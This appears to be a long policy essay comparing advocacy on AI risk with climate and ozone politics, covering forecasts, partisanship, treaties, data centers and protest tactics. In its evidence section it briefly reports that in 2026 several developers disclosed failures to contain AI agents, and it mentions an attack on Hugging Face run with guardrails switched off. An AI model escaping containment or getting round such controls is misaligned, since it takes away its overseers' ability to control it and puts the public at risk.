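Even on the experts' forecast, AGI could arrive before a twenty-year effort begun in 2026 is finished. After allowing for the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, their figures imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, it is roughly one in three by 2046.

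Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to distrust the later dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey may have underestimated it too. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Still, underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't mean that the later dates are wrong by decades.

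The early dates depend heavily on one report. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. Since one report changed the forecast this much, it may change again. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and argues that a plan is bad if it works only on short timelines or only on longer ones.

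Short timelines make delay more harmful and mistakes harder to repair. A group that planned to spend two years quietly building support before going public would still be preparing when the superhuman AI researcher arrived. American climate campaigners had 25 years between the first signs of a split among voters and the Inflation Reduction Act, but an AI campaign that turned Republicans against it in early 2027 might have only months to recover. Voters can't replace President Trump before January 2029, so if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, a campaign would have to influence him, the Congress elected in 2026 and a few company heads.

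Short timelines favor going public unless officials and companies are close to a quiet agreement on a slowdown, which a loud campaign could wreck. Without such an agreement in prospect, a campaign has little to damage, because a bipartisan law that might have passed in 2038 would come too late to matter much. But if the Forecasting Research Institute's median date is right, a party split would have decades to do harm, and campaigners would have time to take more care to avoid one.

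Publicizing a specific date is also risky. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, recalls that many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science described many separate thresholds. When warming passed 1.5°C in 2024, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. People who tell voters that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 may have to offer a similar explanation in 2028.

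### Evidence that people can check

Researchers can measure warming and the physics behind it is settled, whereas the most alarming claims about AI are forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan co-wrote in 2024 and reposted in October 2026, argues that no validated model produces these probabilities. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability should be able to explain to them where it came from, and it can't if the forecaster was guessing. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and isn't hostile to forecasting in general.

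His objection is strongest against campaigns that rely on a numerical estimate. It applies less to the incidents of 2026, because the evidence from them doesn't depend on a model. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. These failures are good evidence that developers can't reliably confine their current agents, but weaker evidence about extinction, much as the drought of 1988 was weak evidence about the climate of 2050.

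Public concern about an incident also fades quickly. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, the attack on Hugging Face shocked people, then they heard that the guardrails had been deliberately switched off for the test, and then the news moved on. The essay compares this with Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which did not lead to change in proportion to the problem. It draws on the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that a crisis transforms policy only when there are also a disruptive movement and ready alternatives. If that is right, quiet work can supply the alternatives but cannot create the movement.

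Outsiders also depend on AI companies for much of the evidence, whereas anyone could study the atmosphere. Only Anthropic, for example, can see how fast its own research is going. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence because it might help competitors. One skeptic complained that the report was "missing too much". METR has access only because Anthropic allows it, which gives researchers a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Public pressure for a law requiring disclosure might eventually produce better evidence, but it could also make researchers lose the access they have now.

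### What to ask for

In May 2023, just after he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that it was easy to say what to do about climate change. "You just stop burning carbon," he said, and things would eventually be okay. He said it wasn't at all clear what to do about AI, and he thought the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause was unrealistic.

Hinton's comparison makes climate policy sound simpler than it was. Governments have argued for decades over carbon taxes, subsidies and who should cut first. "Stop training more powerful models" is as short a demand as "stop burning carbon", and groups like PauseAI already make it. But if the world stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air, warming would roughly stop, whereas a pause in AI only postpones the danger unless researchers use the time to learn how to control more capable systems. Nobody can say how long that would take.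 Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because companies aren't on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

Other proposals are harder to explain to the public. In an article for Time, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty of "if-then commitments", which would take effect if tests found that AI had certain dangerous capabilities. Specialists would have to choose the capabilities and design the tests, and they can do that without publicity. A mass campaign could still ask for human control of AI and leave the details to specialists. But voters couldn't easily tell whether the resulting law did what they had asked for, whereas anyone can look up whether carbon emissions have fallen.

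### What voters would give up

Voters can see the cost of a carbon tax in the price of gasoline. Slower AI development would impose no such direct charge. Voters would keep the AI products they already use and wait longer for better ones.

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that restraint is much harder to advocate on AI than on climate, because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. That depends on how many people believe the promises about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and almost 70 percent of superforecasters. So the specialists whom advocates try to persuade through quiet work expect to lose more from a slowdown than the public expects to, and the public may be easier to persuade to accept those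 losses.

This advantage could shrink. According to an article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and the chip designer Nvidia is worth more than $5 trillion. Many Americans own some of these shares through their retirement accounts. A government can introduce a carbon tax at a low rate, but announcing a pause could reduce people's savings the same day.

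The article also suggests taxing AI profits and putting some of the money into a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway did with oil revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for such a fund. It might be good policy, especially if AI destroys many jobs. But Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its fund, and a national version for AI would give every voter a stake in the industry's growth. Campaigners would find it easier to win support for slower progress before those payments begin.

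### How many people have to comply

Climate policy has to change what billions of people burn, drive and eat, while AI policy could start with a small number of organizations. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, and a handful of laboratories train the leading models. A government could restrict all of them without asking the public to change its daily habits.

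AI may differ from climate change in that a few dozen executives and officials could slow it down. Of the differences between the two issues, this is the best argument for quiet work, since there would seem to be little need to persuade a hundred million voters. But the few companies those executives run have a great deal of money and easy access to the officials. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* lists the shift of power from public to private hands first among three obstacles to governing AI. Even if these companies can hire better lobbyists than their critics, they may still worry about what voters think.

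The number of companies may also grow. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, a policy research group, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. They want society to prepare to live with dangerous AI as well as try to prevent it. If training becomes cheap enough for hundreds of organizations, controlling AI will be more like controlling carbon emissions, and quiet work will lose much of the advantage of having only a few companies to influence.

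### Rivalry with China

Every country would like others to pay for cutting emissions, but few fear that a rival's coal plants will let it dominate the world. Some governments do fear something like this from a rival's AI. act65's *Why AGI is not like climate change* describes the problem as a game between two rivals. If both hold back, each scores 3. If one races while the other holds back, the racer scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both race, each scores 2. Racing scores higher whatever the other side does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 1), so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

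The result depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone, which assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Suppose leaders on both sides come to believe that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably destroy the winner too, and that payoff falls to 1. Each side then does better to hold back if its rival does, because holding back together is worth 3. Racing is still better if the rival races, so each side still needs proof of what the other is doing. But an agreement can now last, because neither side gains by breaking it. Persuading leaders of this danger is therefore extremely valuable. Voters matter less in this game, except that an American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, which in practice means votes from both parties.

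*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea that a country should give up rules to win the AI race. It says this idea assumes that a lead would last, that dropping rules speeds up development, and that the result would make the country safer. The first assumption looks doubtful if Lifland and colleagues are right that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

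Rivalry with China still gives opponents an easy reply to a public campaign, as Kyoto's exemption for developing countries did in the Senate. Negotiators can discuss inspections with Beijing more easily than campaigners can explain them to voters. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against writing China off, because the country went from helping to sink the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009 to making over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because China built a profitable industry by making solar panels but would have to give one up to slow AI.

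### Data centers join the two issues

Data centers have made AI partly an environmental issue. The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now and roughly twice what they used in 2024. Many also evaporate water to cool their computers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons this way in 2023. That is a small share of the country's water use, but a data center's use can matter a great deal where water is scarce.

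Resources cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data center projects. More than a dozen states have recently considered moratoria on building data centers. Campaigners' warnings about extinction have not stopped construction on this scale, so people worried about AI risk have an obvious reason to join the local opposition.

AI risk could come to be seen as a left-wing cause, as climate change is. When the main warnings about AI came from computer scientists and company heads, a Republican had little reason to think of them as left-wing. If he now hears about AI escaping control from the same groups that want to close gas plants, he may associate the two warnings. Trump's "hoax" posts encouraged that association, and AI campaigners would be relying on groups that Republicans already distrust.

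There is little evidence that this has happened yet. Many Republicans oppose local data centers too. People can object to them for reasons that have nothing to do with the climate, such as higher electricity bills or noise, and these don't sound like left-wing complaints.

For the same reason, developers may be able to win them over. *Resources* points out that coal, oil and gas usually have strong support where they are produced, because they bring jobs, royalties and money for schools. A large solar project in Indiana met serious opposition at first but now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and land leases. The article advises AI companies to hire locally and avoid large tax breaks. A data center that followed this advice, ran on solar power and recycled its water might satisfy its neighbors and most environmentalists without making the models it runs any less dangerous.

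### What the two problems still share

The difference in speed between AI and climate change depends partly on whose forecast is right. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares forecasts for AGI with estimates of when parts of the climate might change abruptly. It uses 2037 to 2055 for a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents, a range it calls particularly speculative. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI is correct, AGI might arrive no sooner than that collapse. The two policy problems may then be more alike than people who expect AGI soon assume.

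The law professors Jonathan Wiener and Arden Rowell have made the most systematic comparison. Wiener worked on the first IPCC report and, as Wiener (2026) records in his CV, helped negotiate the 1992 climate convention. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, looked to climate policy for lessons on AGI. Their *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) lists four features that make new technologies hard to regulate:

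1. Regulators know little at first.
2. The technology keeps changing.
3. Extreme outcomes are possible, good or bad.
4. People react to the rules, for example by evading them or through a political backlash.

For the first two, Wiener and Rowell recommend adaptive regulation, in which officials review rules on a schedule and change them as they learn. For extreme outcomes, they suggest imagining specific disasters and planning for them. Because people may get around the rules, Wiener and Rowell want regulators to prepare for harm as well as try to prevent it. Climate campaigners were slow to accept the need for such preparation. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing we can adapt to anything was "a kind of laziness", and he didn't change his mind until about 2008.

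Adaptive regulation depends on having time to learn. A rule reviewed every three years would suit the Forecasting Research Institute's timeline, but on the AI Futures Project's timeline the first review would come too late. Wiener and Rowell's fourth feature applies on any timeline. It also applies to work done without publicity, as the companies' fight against SB 1047 showed.

Resources uses climate economics to answer the complaint that AI forecasts are too uncertain. In 2014 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a small chance of catastrophic warming could justify strong climate policy. The article applies the same reasoning to AI, which it calls "climate change on steroids". Narayanan's essay objects that governments don't prepare for alien invasions either. Weitzman's argument requires some evidence that the catastrophe is plausible. Physics provided that evidence for climate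 change. For AI it has to come from what existing systems do, so the incidents of 2026 matter even to someone who rejects every published probability of catastrophe.

People who work on climate governance also see a closer parallel to AI in solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A few countries or companies could start it without anyone else's consent, and scientists don't fully know what it would do. Like AI, it needs rules before anyone proves that it works on a large scale. It is also cheap compared with cutting emissions, so the hard part is restraining a few eager parties. Mass campaigns have so far played a fairly small part in the debate.

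### What made the ozone treaty fast

Climate conferences are a discouraging model for governing AI. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares them with the international AI summits and notes that the promises countries made in Paris in 2015 have failed to avert warming. Governments did much better at protecting the ozone layer.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. The press covered the warning heavily, many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve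 their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out. Every country has since joined the protocol.

| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Strong theory, cause of the Antarctic loss unproven | Measured warming, known cause | Incidents and disputed forecasts |
| Remedy | Substitute chemicals | Replacing fossil fuels | Slowing down, then unclear |
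| Cost | Small | Large, and spread over everyone | Forgone products, heavy losses for investors |
| Who must comply | A few chemical makers | Billions of emitters | A few chip makers and laboratories |
| Rivalry | Commercial | Mostly commercial | Commercial and military |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica. The evidence for human-caused warming has been stronger than that for many years, but it hasn't produced a comparable treaty. Better evidence therefore doesn't explain why governments acted faster on ozone, which is good news for people who worry about the lack of consensus on AI risk.

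The remedy and its cost probably mattered more. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also helped that a handful of companies could change what everyone else used. President Reagan's economic advisers concluded that the skin cancer deaths avoided were worth far more than the cost, and the Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. A loud public warning 13 years before the treaty hadn't divided the parties. But most voters gave up only a type of spray can, so the case is weak evidence that publicity would be as harmless for a costly policy.

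Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has a small number of producers. But nobody can yet offer those companies a substitute that is equally capable and known to be safe. If researchers found one at a modest extra cost, AI would resemble the ozone problem much more than climate change, and a fast agreement would become more plausible. Technical work could therefore do more for a treaty than campaigning.

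The ozone treaty also dealt with reluctant countries in a way that AI negotiators could copy. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991. An AI agreement could deny advanced chips to countries outside it, though China is trying hard to make its own. No fund could easily compensate a government for giving up what it sees as a military advantage.

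Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to catch. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from Korea and Japan. Emissions then fell. A secret training run releases no distinctive gas, so inspectors would have to track chips and electricity use, or get inside the data centers.

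## When and how to take AI risk public

People worried about AI are asking for much more than the ozone campaigners did, and they disagree about how to ask. Some want to build organizations first and change public opinion slowly. Others want to keep the movement out of other political arguments, warn everyone as bluntly as possible, accept help from any party that offers it, or protest in the streets. Climate politics offers evidence on all of these approaches, but some of the people recommending them haven't looked at it.

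### Building institutions first

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* makes the fullest case for patience. According to the essay, AI's effects over the next few years will probably resemble problems that society more or less knows how to handle, with the most serious dangers coming later. Campaigners can therefore use the early years to create the conditions for managing AI risk. They need organizations that know politicians and their staff before there is a bill to write. They also need a broad coalition that includes people worried about spam or deepfakes. Small victories would help too. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to watermark AI-generated content, governments could require companies to use it, and people would get used to the idea of regulating AI.

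The essay argues that public opinion should move at the same pace, and warns that people reject ideas too far outside the Overton window, the range of views most people consider reasonable. Its example of a bad message is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, which proposed that countries accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. According to the essay, the proposal is logical, but an ordinary reader probably couldn't follow the reasoning in a single page. Its example of a successful shift is General Motors, which announced in 2021 that it planned to stop selling cars with combustion engines. An activist in the 1970s would have found that unbelievable. But General Motors has since scaled back its plans for electric cars, so this kind of progress can reverse.

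The Inflation Reduction Act is the best evidence for patience. According to the essay, many of its details were well designed because climate organizations had spent years working on policy and getting to know the people who would write the law. But Congress undid much of the act three years later, which suggests that the organizations were better at shaping the law than at protecting it.

One reader of the essay called climate activism a mostly negative example. He complained that campaigners had told each generation that the world had about 15 years left, and that Germany had given up nuclear power while still burning coal. He credited the real progress to obscure officials who approved subsidies for solar panels, and thought visible politics only did harm. He has a point about the deadlines, but visible politics produced both Germany's solar subsidies and its nuclear phase-out. A government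 that included the Green Party passed the renewable energy law in 2000 that gave officials solar subsidies to approve, and the same government decided to phase out nuclear power.

Patience also requires time, and on the shorter AI forecasts there isn't enough of it.

### The failed bargain on cap-and-trade

*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) examines what happened when climate groups had money, experts and friends in government but few organized voters. In 2007, several environmental groups and large corporations launched the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to agree on a cap-and-trade plan to take to Congress. Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its chief executive to negotiate. Major foundations committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to a new climate organization whose priorities included a cap on American emissions.

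The companies had more power than the environmental groups in these negotiations. A company could push for favorable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the resulting bill, but an environmental group couldn't attack a deal it had just signed. The environmental groups also needed a law more than the companies did, so they kept giving way, for example on how many free pollution permits the companies would get.

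The climate groups spent heavily on reaching the public. Al Gore's organization had $80 million to $100 million a year, and another campaign spent about $50 million on advertising while the Senate considered the cap-and-trade bill. But the advertisements mostly asked people to care about the climate and didn't explain what Congress was doing. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what cap-and-trade meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed it would raise each family's gas and electricity costs by up to $3,100 a year.

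Skocpol compares this with the campaign for President Obama's health care law. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, required each organization on its steering committee to commit two staff members and half a million dollars in resources. It had local groups in dozens of Democrats' districts. In January 2010 a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote in the Senate. Local groups urged nervous members of Congress to pass the health bill anyway, and it became law in March. The climate bill had no such network, and the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on it in July.

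This comparison rests on one success and one failure, and the two bills differed in other ways. The Senate had passed its health bill before the Massachusetts election, so Democrats could finish without a sixtieth vote, but it had not passed a climate bill. Health reform also offered people insurance, while a cap on carbon would have raised prices for most of them. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* adds that luck mattered, and that without the filibuster, or with a recession at a different time, the climate bill would have passed and everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy.

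These objections weaken Skocpol's comparison with health care more than her account of the unequal bargain, which also applies directly to AI. OpenAI's leaders have asked for regulation in general while the company opposed particular bills, much as USCAP's corporate members were also free to do. A safety group that negotiates privately with AI companies should therefore ask what the companies' lobbyists will do once the talks end. It also needs a way to put pressure on the companies if they change their minds.

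Skocpol wanted to continue inside negotiations, but with campaigners in Washington working with a network of groups in the states. She also wanted the bill to give ordinary people something they could understand. One proposal from 2010 would have taxed carbon and returned the money to citizens as a yearly dividend. But Skocpol, who provides the strongest evidence for building a movement, did not think it could be bipartisan. She called for "broad popular mobilization on the center left" because she expected Republican hardliners to stop their colleagues from compromising, and thought moderates would need years to win the party back.

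Another reply to Skocpol, Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, points out that a partial health care law still helps people, but small steps may come too late for a problem with a time limit. A modest carbon price would have achieved more if Congress had passed it twenty years earlier. Early victories on AI have the same weakness. A watermarking rule might make later laws easier to pass, but it would do almost nothing to contain a system that was already dangerous.

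### Staying out of other political arguments

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth, goes on television to warn everyone, and spends the rest of her time posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how worried she really was. The essay accepts that AI policy is political but objects to "hobby politics", meaning public opinions on everything else, because each one puts off some people who might have listened. It proposes three rules:

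1. AI safety organizations should take no positions on other subjects, and should endorse candidates only over AI safety, if at all.
2. The more public someone's role in AI safety is, the more that person should keep quiet about other causes.
3. The movement should deliberately recruit champions on both the left and the right.

The post for effective altruists that compared AI with gun control offers more procedural advice, much of it from ozone policy and aviation safety. It suggests that AI companies report failures to a confidential database, as pilots do. Politicians from both parties would attend annual briefings, and journalists of different political leanings would get early access to the same findings. AI safety groups would stay neutral toward AI ethics, a field that studies problems like biased software and that the post describes as left-coded.

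These are sensible steps, though they come from someone who admits to not being an expert on politicization. They would mostly reach specialists and can't stop a president from calling AI risk a hoax. A confidential database would also hide the kind of incident that made the public pay attention in 2026.

Some readers of the second-cause essay objected to keeping a distance from the left. One argued that people on the left already want to restrict AI, and that the AI safety community's aversion to them had done real damage. He thought many safety-minded people, lacking the left's suspicion of profit, had joined AI companies and helped them race. The author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, and that a movement based on the belief that AI is powerful would be an odd partner for people who think it doesn't work. He also named several Republicans who had expressed serious concern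 about AI, including Marsha Blackburn, Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley.

Other readers questioned whether the rules were practical or aimed at the right division. One said many people in AI safety see it and their other causes as the same problem, because all of them involve failures of coordination. Another pointed out that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, are almost evenly divided over climate action. He suspected AI safety would split nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right.

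The climate record gives the second-cause argument only limited support. One reader brought up Greta Thunberg because she had moved on from climate to other causes. But she began her school strike in 2018, when American voters had already been moving apart on warming for about two decades, so her later causes can't explain why they split. The League of Conservation Voters' decision to score votes on voting rights is a clearer example of what the essay warns about, but it also came long after the split. Still, an organization gives up very little by following the first two rules, so it doesn't need strong evidence to adopt them.

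The third rule is harder to follow. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an account of talking to Republican lawmakers, reports "hints of progress" and advises sending actual conservatives. It found that lawmakers with no technical background could understand the problem and wanted to act on it. But part of the message was that America must make AI safe to stay competitive. That argument may persuade a Republican to fund safety research but make him less willing to support a pause, because it implies that the country is in a race.

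### Telling everyone plainly

MIRI (2024) took the opposite view of how fast opinion should move. Its communications manager wrote that the institute wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. By then MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical research, and it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

She gave three reasons for speaking bluntly. Many other groups were already building coalitions and making compromises, and their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. Audiences recognize political manipulation and have stopped listening to it. Most importantly, she thought officials would pass a law this drastic only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their own children's.

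MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers, but also their advisers, especially in national security, and the voters policymakers try to please. It kept talking to technical experts because they were the most likely to catch its mistakes. It left protests to other groups. It also planned a short book for general readers, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

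The cap-and-trade campaign gives some support to MIRI's third reason. Skocpol says political consultants told environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health, foreign oil, or almost anything else except catastrophic warming. The public then heard vague reasons to accept a large and confusing law. A clearer warning might have done better, although nobody tested the two approaches against each other.

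*Notes from the other existential risk* says climate campaigners relied too much on fear, which left many people in denial or feeling helpless, and on facts with no connection to daily life. The essay describes the same pattern in warnings about AI. In a survey by Anthropic, 27 percent of people were concerned about AI going rogue, the lowest figure for any risk in the survey, while 64 percent were concerned about losing jobs. At a United Nations meeting on governing AI, the loudest applause was for a call to action about children.

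These are one campaigner's impressions, and the survey result can support either side. A low ranking might mean that people won't listen to warnings about loss of control, or that nobody has yet explained the danger to them well. But the essay is probably right that campaigners need to start from something their listeners already care about.

MIRI's approach also depends on which shows will host its speakers. In the summer of 2023, a LessWrong post titled *I think Eliezer should go on Glenn Beck* proposed that Yudkowsky appear on conservative commentator Glenn Beck's show. Beck had recently devoted two hour-long segments to AI and talked about human extinction without embarrassment. He said he had invited Geoffrey Hinton and others, and that they had declined for political reasons.

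One commenter expected an appearance on a conservative show to do harm, because it would make AI safety seem right-wing and people would stop thinking clearly about it sooner. Another claimed that any cause can win only one of the two parties, and that AI safety should choose the left because it needs government action. Other readers answered that both parties were wary of China, and that refusing to go on conservative shows was likely to create the partisan split everyone feared.

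When asked about his view two years later, the first commenter said that he had probably been wrong and had since made such an appearance himself. His change of mind isn't evidence of how the audience reacted, but the danger he had predicted did not arise. By September 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast, and people worried about AI risk had more reason to want conservative audiences.

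Beck later signed the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64 percent of American adults thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe.

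The Superintelligence Statement was more useful to a campaigner than the 2023 statement on extinction because it made a demand. It also showed Republicans and Democrats that someone on their own side supported it. But none of the political figures who signed was in office, and how much a joint appearance helps depends on whether its participants stand by it. Newt Gingrich and Nancy Pelosi showed the same kind of cross-party support in a 2008 climate advertisement, which Gingrich later disowned. Bannon, at least, was still arguing for caution about AI almost a year after signing, when Trump called the danger a hoax.

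### Accepting partisan allies

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who posts on LessWrong as garrison, agrees that it would be bad if the right turned against AI safety. But he doesn't think partisan supporters would make that happen, because he expects a cause this popular and salient to help whoever adopts it and hurt rivals who resist it.

Lovely's main evidence is that President Trump retreated from his tariffs and from his immigration crackdown in Minneapolis while Democrats were attacking him over both. The policies were unpopular, so the attacks hurt him. Republicans also attacked President Biden over the border, which did not make him want looser controls. Lovely regards Trump as perhaps the only person who could bring about a pause on his own, and thinks the way to move him is to make AI a much bigger issue. Many of the people with large enough audiences to do that are partisans. Lovely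 would fund groups on both sides, as corporations do, and expects few to refuse the money.

The tariff example is weaker than it looks, because investors may have influenced Trump more than Democrats did. When he suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025, government bonds had just fallen sharply, and he told reporters he had been watching the bond market. On AI, investors would probably push him against a pause, because it would hurt some of the most valuable companies in the world. Lovely admits that getting Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market will be exceedingly difficult.

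Two cases from environmental history fit Lovely's argument well. In both, a politician who took up an issue made his opponents more eager to claim it. In 1970, some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and Richard Nixon competed over clean air with Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator who seemed likely to run against him. The resulting law was stronger than either had first proposed. In Britain, David Cameron's support for a climate law put pressure on the Labour government to introduce one.

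But partisan support also drove people away. Bob Inglis, the Republican congressman who lost his primary in 2010, had once dismissed climate change. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he says that all he knew about it was that Al Gore wanted action, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me". He changed his mind years later, after visiting Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with a congressional committee. This reaction spread even though climate action was popular. Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* notes that most Americans want the government to do more about climate, while about a third, mostly Republicans, dispute that humans are changing it at all.

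Lovely could answer, with some justification, that climate was never salient enough. In a 2021 Pew survey, only 10 percent of Republicans called climate change a top concern, compared with 49 percent of Democrats, so a Republican politician had little to lose by ignoring it. Nixon, by contrast, faced voters in both parties who could see and smell the pollution. The climate record therefore suggests that a partisan champion helps if the other party's voters already care about the issue and may do harm if they don't, which is a narrower rule than Lovely's.

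AI does not clearly meet that condition yet. Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but few midterm voters seem to have chosen a candidate because of it. If Bernie Sanders leads the campaign for a pause while Republicans are only mildly concerned, he could have the effect on some of them that Gore had on Inglis. After another incident like the Hugging Face attack, the same speeches might do much more good.

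Some people on LessWrong draw the opposite conclusion and want to keep AI out of the news for as long as possible, because Congress passes bipartisan bills more easily when the public isn't paying attention. This might have worked in 2023. By late 2026, Trump had attacked the cause by name and rival super PACs had fought an election over AI, so campaigners could no longer keep the issue obscure.

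### Protest

Protests about AI risk have been small. Transformer quotes Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, saying that the people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi thought a brief PauseAI protest was too easy to ignore, so in 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. A few others also went on hunger strike in the San Francisco Bay Area and India. Unlike most climate hunger strikers, they made demands of companies instead of governments.

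Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames the small numbers partly on the demands, because few people will march for something as hedged as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does. The article instead favors building a broad coalition around public anger at unaccountable billionaires. The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes this because he expects such a movement to adopt misguided proposals and make serious AI safety groups look like cranks. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer he had a similar fear that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would take over. He gave arguments about data centers' water use as an example.

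Climate campaigners have had the same argument about their *radical flank*, the activists who use more confrontational tactics than the rest of a movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, told Transformer that these activists can help the whole movement by drawing attention to its issue, or tarnish it, particularly if they turn violent. Her example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much bigger issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. However, British energy bills roughly doubled over the following year, which gave the government a strong reason to care about insulation regardless of the protests.

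Better evidence comes from a study of Just Stop Oil, which blocked London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Özden surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the blockade and published the results in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to support Friends of the Earth. The change is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who missed the news. It also measured support for an organization, not for any policy.

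Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had found the same pattern in two online experiments on animal rights and climate, with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. The effect came from extreme tactics, not extreme goals, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. But Feinberg and Willer have also found that extreme tactics reduce support for the protesters and their movement. In a 2022 survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 46 percent of Americans said that disruptive climate protests made them less supportive of climate action, and 13 percent said more supportive. People can't always predict what will change their minds, but the survey is a reason not to assume that British results apply in America.

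AI safety may get less out of a radical flank than the climate movement has. Comparison with radicals only helps moderates if the public can tell the two apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, but few voters could name an AI safety group, so they might judge all of them by whichever one made the news. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone said to be a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal in its name, but a voter who had never heard of either group would probably remember the threat.

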